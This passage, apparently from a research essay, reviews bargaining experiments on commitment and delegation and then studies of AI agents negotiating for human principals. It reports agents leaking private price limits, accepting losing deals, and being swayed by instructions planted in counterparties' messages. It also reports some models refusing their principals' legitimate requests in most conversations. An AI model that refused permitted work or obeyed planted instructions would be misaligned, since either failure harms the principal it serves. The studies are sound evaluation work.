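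A third of the participants played an ordinary ultimatum game, in which the proposer made an offer without knowing the responder's minimum. In a second group, the responder could first announce a binding minimum, which worked like a seller's irrevocable floor. Among the rest, both players could announce binding minimums at the same time. A responder who could bind herself should have demanded €10, leaving the proposer with the €2 he would get anyway.

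No responder did this. Their average commitment was about €6.45, and the most common was €6, half the total. Proposers in the ordinary game had nearly the same opportunity, since they too could make a demand that the other side should accept, but they demanded considerably more, and their demands rose with practice. A general preference for equal shares therefore can't explain the responders' restraint.

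The modest limits still raised the responder's earnings. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate that in the last round, being able to commit raised them from about €3.63 to €5.94 when only she could do so. The proposer's earnings barely changed, from €5.91 to €5.73. As with the public blindfold, nearly all of the gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed. Agreement in the last round was about 21 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game. In the 20-or-50 sale, by contrast, a floor of 90 created no new sales and only took money from the buyer.

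When both players could commit, the proposer had good reason to wait, because he could then see the responder's minimum and offer exactly that, whereas committing in advance risked a clash. Most proposers committed anyway. By the end, almost everyone in both roles was demanding €5 or €6, so the danger of deadlock from simultaneous commitments largely disappeared. That is encouraging, but €12 is easy to split evenly, and limits could still clash where the two sides disagree about what is fair.

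Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity best explains the results, along with a concern for equal freedom of choice. A responder who demands more than half rules out an equal split, and the proposer may reject the demand out of spite. A responder who stops at half leaves the proposer a reasonable deal and little reason to retaliate. On this account, a limit's strength depends partly on whether the other side regards it as decent.

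People don't always make their commitments firm. Chlaß and Miettinen describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose both a minimum and a penalty for accepting less, and told the proposer both figures. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make backing down irrational, but responders often set it lower. Their choices didn't depend on whether they knew the proposer had made a commitment, even though clashing commitments would leave both worse off.

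### Sending someone else

In *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes*, Bazerman, Neale and colleagues (1992) found that a property sold for more when the parties used an agent than when they dealt with each other directly, but negotiations also failed more often. Using a mediator did not change the price. A price floor would produce both effects of using an agent, but an agent's fee could do the same without any limit on authority, because it leaves less money for the buyer and seller to divide.

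People who bargain face to face in the laboratory nearly always find the available gains, but real negotiations often break down. In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter et al. (2000) suggest that this is because real principals usually send agents, and in their experiment bargaining was substantially less efficient when agents did it. This result fits the theoretical worry that commitments made through agents will sometimes be incompatible. It also shows that sending an agent does not generally rescue deals, even though visible limits did so in Jena.

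Delegation can also help bargainers for reasons unrelated to commitment. In *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), players in an ultimatum game bargained through delegates. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, whether or not they had a choice about delegating. A proposer doesn't need commitment, because the offer is already final. Responders may have been less willing to punish an unfair offer when a delegate had made it, or when rejecting it would also hurt the delegate.

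According to Chlaß and Miettinen, responders in this experiment gained from sending a delegate when the proposer could see the delegate's incentives. Fershtman and Gneezy found that the responder's share fell when the proposer couldn't see the delegation, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Koçkesen and Ok had argued that hiring an agent could suggest a tough contract. The proposers in this experiment concluded nearly the opposite, which is another reason to show the mandate.

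Some people also falsely claim to have delegated a decision to avoid blame. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), a proposer could let a third party decide how to share the money, and could tell the responder who had decided. The responder could not check. A significant share of proposers decided themselves but claimed that the third party had. A counterparty who hears that "head office" set the price therefore has reason to doubt it.

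None of these experiments withheld a client's reservation value from an agent while leaving everything else the same, so they can't show the effect of that omission alone. *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (Loewenstein and Moore, 2004) comes closer to showing a benefit from withholding facts. When disputants shared information that was open to several interpretations, each side read it in its own favour, their expectations moved further apart, and they took longer to settle. A principal might therefore benefit from keeping ambiguous evidence from a human negotiator. Withholding a reservation value of 20 would not prevent this problem, because that figure isn't ambiguous.

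### Which effects depend on incentives?

One way to sort these results is to ask which would remain if the participants were transparent agents that cared only about their own payoffs. In the Cologne experiment, such a responder would accept €1 in every version, because the alternative is nothing. The proposer would therefore always offer A and get €6, whether informed, ignorant by accident or ignorant by choice. The advantage that proposers gained from a delegate in Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment would probably disappear too, since a proposer facing a purely selfish responder can take nearly everything even without a delegate.

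The second player would still benefit from publicly refusing to look at the first player's demand. A selfish first player takes at least 99 of the 100 points when the second player will see the demand, but cannot do this when the second player won't. If both agents settle on an equal split, the second player would gain 49 or 50 points by refusing to look, compared with about 12 in Copenhagen. Their incentives alone don't lead them to an equal split, because when neither can react to the other, any pair of demands that adds up to 100 is stable.

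Binding limits should also be more powerful when both sides are selfish. A selfish responder in the Jena experiment would commit to €10, and a selfish proposer would have no reason to retaliate. The human results therefore probably understate how much a seller could gain by committing to a floor against a buyer who cares only about profit, and overstate how much the seller could gain by appearing uninformed.

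Transparent agents need not be selfish. A buyer might still follow Yudkowsky's rule, but that rule makes no allowance for a delegate's ignorance. In Cologne, over half of the proposers who visibly declined to look said they would have made the same offer knowing its effect. A human responder can only guess at this, but a buyer that can read the principal's decision procedure can check whether the principal would have demanded 90 anyway, so sending an uninformed delegate does not excuse the demand.

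When a person buys from a software delegate, blame and fairness still affect one side of the bargain. Huang et al., in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, find that how much fairness influences deals between buyers and sellers depends heavily on what the parties know. A buyer who values an item at 100 may refuse a price of 90 out of resentment if they know it is worth only 20 to the seller. A seller who expects to deal with people therefore has a reason to hide what the item is worth to it, even when its price floor is irrevocable and whether or not its own delegate knows that value.

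## What happens when AI agents bargain for a principal?

Someone who asks an AI agent to sell a bicycle has to give it some idea of an acceptable price, but may not want any buyer to know how low they would go. They can trust the agent with their true minimum, or give it a higher figure and keep the minimum secret.

People have already faced this choice with real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market held in December 2025 among 69 employees in San Francisco. Anthropic's Claude model interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted to negotiate. The answers became instructions for that person's agent, which posted listings and haggled with the other agents on Slack. The employees could not step in or be consulted. The agents made 186 deals worth a total of just over $4,000, and the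 employees then swapped the goods.

Some agents disclosed their budgets. One announced that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle, though other agents may already have known this because every participant had a $100 budget. Another agent asked $75 for a broken folding bike, and they settled on $65. In a parallel run of the market, a smaller model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic controlled for asking price, the effect of the instruction was not statistically significant. The asking prices people gave their agents seem to have mattered more than the bargaining style they requested, though these sellers may have owned better items.

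In the same market, an agent that knew too little about its principal bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees in six offices after a five-minute chat with each. When comparing two books, the agents matched their principal's ranking 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about people, and less because of how they traded. These results show the risk of withholding a principal's tastes, which an agent needs to find a good trade at all. An agent that lacks only its principal's lowest price can still find the trade, but may turn it down.

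### How often agents give the number away

The main reason to withhold a limit from an AI agent is that the agent may reveal it. Li and Shi tested 13 models on tasks in which an agent acts for one person while talking to another. In their used-car example, the agent names the seller's $12,000 minimum as soon as the buyer asks for it, and later adds that the seller seems "pretty motivated". An agent that didn't know the minimum couldn't reveal it, but could still say that the seller seems motivated, which may be nearly as useful to the buyer.

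Nine of the models handled most of these tasks well. They still leaked a private limit, such as a minimum price, in 2% of conversations on the main set of tasks and 9% on a fresh set. Three other models never leaked a limit but refused so often that they failed to meet their own principal's legitimate requests in 67% of conversations on the main set and 82% on the fresh set.

Leak rates were often much higher in Liu's benchmark, reaching 80% for one of the 17 models. Even the model with the best overall record sometimes disclosed its limit, once while making a threat. After an internet company offered a $140 credit on a bill, the agent replied that its client would settle for $165, but would file a formal complaint if they could not agree on at least $145. The true limit was $145, which the company paid.

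In 16 of the 17 models, the agent stated its principal's limit more often than it accepted a deal worse than that limit. Some counterparties in the benchmark probe for private facts or plant instructions in their messages. Planted instructions raised the overall rate of breaches by 16 percentage points, and probing raised it by 4. An agent that doesn't know the limit can't reveal it in response to either tactic, but a planted instruction can still lead it to accept an offer it should have taken to its principal first.

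### What the other side does with it

A leaked limit harms the principal only if the counterparty uses it. To measure the harm, Liu added one sentence stating the reservation value to the first message of two small models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B. Liu scored results from 0 (the limit) to 1 (the best deal). In cases where the model reached a deal both with and without the added sentence and had not already revealed the limit, the sentence lowered the average score by about 0.3. The models also closed fewer deals, by 18 and 11 percentage points. These figures are close to a worst case, because Liu's scripted counterparty fully exploits every disclosed limit.

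When the counterparty was itself a language model, its knowing the negotiator's limit sometimes helped the negotiator instead of hurting it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran 320 negotiations with each of five models. In two of their conditions, the seller knew its own limit and only a range for the buyer's, and the conditions differed in whether the buyer knew the seller's limit. For all five models, the seller did better when the buyer knew, by 5 to 21 percentage points of the available gains. Buyers also did better when the seller knew their limit.

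Relying on this would be risky. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a buyer that can see the seller's limit. Against an untrained seller, training lowered the price it paid by about 45% of the bargaining range. When the researchers hid the seller's limit from the same trained buyer, the reduction was only 12% to 21%. Part of the difference may arise because the buyer had trained with the limit visible, but the result still suggests that a leak becomes expensive once someone has trained the other side to exploit it.

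Newer models can exploit an opponent's limit without special training, depending on who makes the last offer. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten models bargain over a single item. Each agent knew its own value. It learned either nothing about the other side, only whether a profitable price existed, or the other side's exact value.

In the shortest version, one agent made an offer and the other could only accept or reject it. When GPT-5.1 sellers made the offer knowing only that a profitable price existed, they took 69% of the gains in the deals they closed. When both sides knew both values, the sellers took 97%. When the buyer made the offer instead, the sellers' share fell from 27% to 0.4% if the buyer knew the seller's value. The 0.4% share is close to what theory predicts for a take-it-or-leave-it offer from such a buyer.

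With six messages instead of two, several models reached much more even agreements. Under full information, the average agreement between Claude Opus 5.5 agents was about as balanced as a 64–36 split. Grok 4.7's results changed little, with sellers taking 98.7% when they moved first and 17.4% when the buyer moved first. To decide whether to hide its limit, a principal would need to know which model it faces and who can make the final offer, but it often knows neither.

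Secrecy can also help both sides. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions with three buyers and three sellers, each naming a price once. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 95% of the possible gains when they knew only how the traders ranked by value and cost. When they knew every trader's exact value or cost, sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and the share of possible gains achieved fell to 64%.

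All of these results concern what the counterparty knows. Every agent knew its own principal's value, so the results show what a leak costs or how often it happens, but not how an agent would bargain if it had never known that value.

### Knowing the limit and keeping to it

Telling an agent its principal's limit does not always stop it from accepting a bad deal. In 270 bargaining games, Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept an offer that would have left it worse off than no deal. In 11 of those cases, it recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation. In one case, a buyer to whom the item was worth 41.4 tried to accept a price of 55 while noting that it would lose 13.6. A safeguard in the experiment blocked the trade.

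Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They ran 9,840 negotiations in which buyer and seller agents, based on nine models, bargained over a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew the state of demand. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest group never did. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check on profits for the weaker models.

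Such a check doesn't require the negotiating model to know the limit. Liu tried a code guard on one model. The guard blocked any binding step the principal had not authorised, which removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements. But the model still disclosed its limit, because the guard did not screen its messages. Combining the check with a model that never sees the limit would deal with both problems, though Liu did not test this.

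An agent can also act on an outdated limit. When Liu's simulated user tightened the limit partway through a negotiation, 13% of the later agreements met the old limit but not the new one. These agents had received the new limit and failed to apply it. A fully isolated delegate would never receive it, and would accept any offer between the old limit and the new one.

A principal that withholds information from its agent can also lose good deals, but agents lose some good deals even when they know everything they need. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, the item cost the seller 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to the buyer. The seller's agent noted privately that an offer of 25 would earn it 2.6, told the buyer that 25 was below its cost, and then turned down 26. An agent that did not know the cost might have turned down the same offers out of caution.

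### Is it worth withholding the limit?

Whether to tell an AI agent the principal's true limit depends on how often the agent leaks it and how often the agent needs it to make a sale. Suppose the owner of a bicycle would accept $50, and half the likely buyers would pay up to $60 and the other half up to $100. The owner tells an agent about the $50 limit but asks it to hold out for $70 and go lower only if it must. If the agent sells to the $100 buyers for $70 and to the $60 buyers for $55, the owner gains an average of $12.50 over the limit. If the agent leaks the limit, every buyer pays $50 and the owner gains nothing.

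An agent that knows only the $70 figure and treats it as the minimum sells to the keen buyers for $70 and loses the others. The owner gains $10 on average, and the agent has no lower number to leak. Withholding the $50 figure is therefore better if an agent that knew it would leak it more than 20% of the time. In Liu's tests, 11 of the 17 models disclosed their limit at least that often.

| Buyers who would pay no more than $60 | Leak rate above which withholding is better |
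|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 50% |

The example assumes that buyers fully exploit a leak, but many of the models in these studies did not. Liu tested only open-weight models of up to 120 billion parameters, with reasoning turned off or set low, and stronger models may leak less. The nine better models in Li and Shi's tests leaked a private limit in 2% to 9% of conversations, and telling a similar agent the true minimum could easily be the better choice.

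The owner can recover the lost sales by letting the agent ask about offers below $70. In Liu's benchmark, asking takes the agent only one turn. But a keen buyer can pretend to have a limit of $60, and the owner may well accept an offer of $55. Alternatively, a separate program could hold the $50 figure and decide which offers to accept, while the language model writes the messages. A buyer could still learn something about the figure from which offers the program accepted, but could not talk the model into revealing it.

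As in the 20-or-50 sale, a binding minimum that buyers could see would make the secrecy unnecessary, because keen buyers who knew about the $50 would still have to pay $70.

### Giving the agent a different number

In one experiment, Liang and Xu did give agents a figure that differed from their principal's own. The figure measured patience, which works a little like a reservation value because a party that loses less by waiting can hold out for more. They told each agent how quickly a deal lost value. At a setting of 0.9, for example, each extra round of talks cut the value by a tenth. They then calculated what the resulting deals would be worth to a principal for whom deals actually lost value at a different rate.

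When the principal's true figure was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers if their instructions also said 0.9. As buyers, five of the nine did better with a lower figure, so their principals would have gained by telling them that delay was more costly than it was. When the true figure was 0.7, seven of the nine did better as sellers with instructions that said 0.9.

This is some evidence that an agent with the wrong idea of its principal's interests can serve that principal better. But Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the gains. The agents were also misinformed, whereas an uninformed delegate lacks the figure altogether. The counterparty received the same false figure and had no reason to doubt it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the agent's belief from that of the counterparty's. If the counterparty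 could inspect how an uninformed delegate was built, it would know that the principal's true position was different.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies withholds a principal's limit from its own agent while keeping everything else the same, and none tells the counterparty how the agent was built. An experiment could do both by independently varying whether a seller's agent knows the seller's limit, whether code prevents it from going below that limit, and whether the buyer learns about this arrangement.

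The 20-or-50 sale would suit this purpose. Every delegate would be told to refuse any price below 90, whether the true value was 20 or 50, so that the floor would not reveal the value. The table shows the seller's average gain if everyone behaved as theory predicts and the buyer made a single offer. A buyer who learned nothing about the delegate would assume it was an ordinary informed seller and offer 50.

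| Seller's delegate | Buyer knows how it was built | Buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Informed, free to go below 90 | 15 | 15 |
| Uninformed, free to go below 90 | 0 | 15 |
| Informed, unable to go below 90 | 55 | 0 |
| Uninformed, unable to go below 90 | 55 | 0 |

In theory, the delegate's knowledge matters only when the delegate is free to go below 90 and the buyer knows how it was built. Language models might well behave differently. A model that has seen only the figure 90 may treat it as the true value and refuse 35, so ignorance would make it firmer even without a binding floor. A model that knows the value is 20 may reveal it during a longer conversation, or concede too soon. To distinguish these effects, the researchers would need to record when delegates reveal the value or try to sell below 90, and ask each delegate afterwards what it thought the item was worth to its principal.

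If experimenters show the buyer an informed delegate's instructions, they should black out the value. Otherwise the buyer would learn whether it is 20 or 50, which would cut the gain in the top left of the table from 15 to zero. The buyers should include people and models trained to make a profit, since both may respond differently from an ordinary chatbot. A further version could let the principal step in after a refusal, to test whether buyers hold out to deal with the principal.

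If the seller's gains had a standard deviation of about 20, roughly 250 negotiations for each of the eight combinations would usually be enough to detect a difference of 5. The whole experiment would need about 2,000 negotiations, roughly a fifth of the number Liang and Xu ran.
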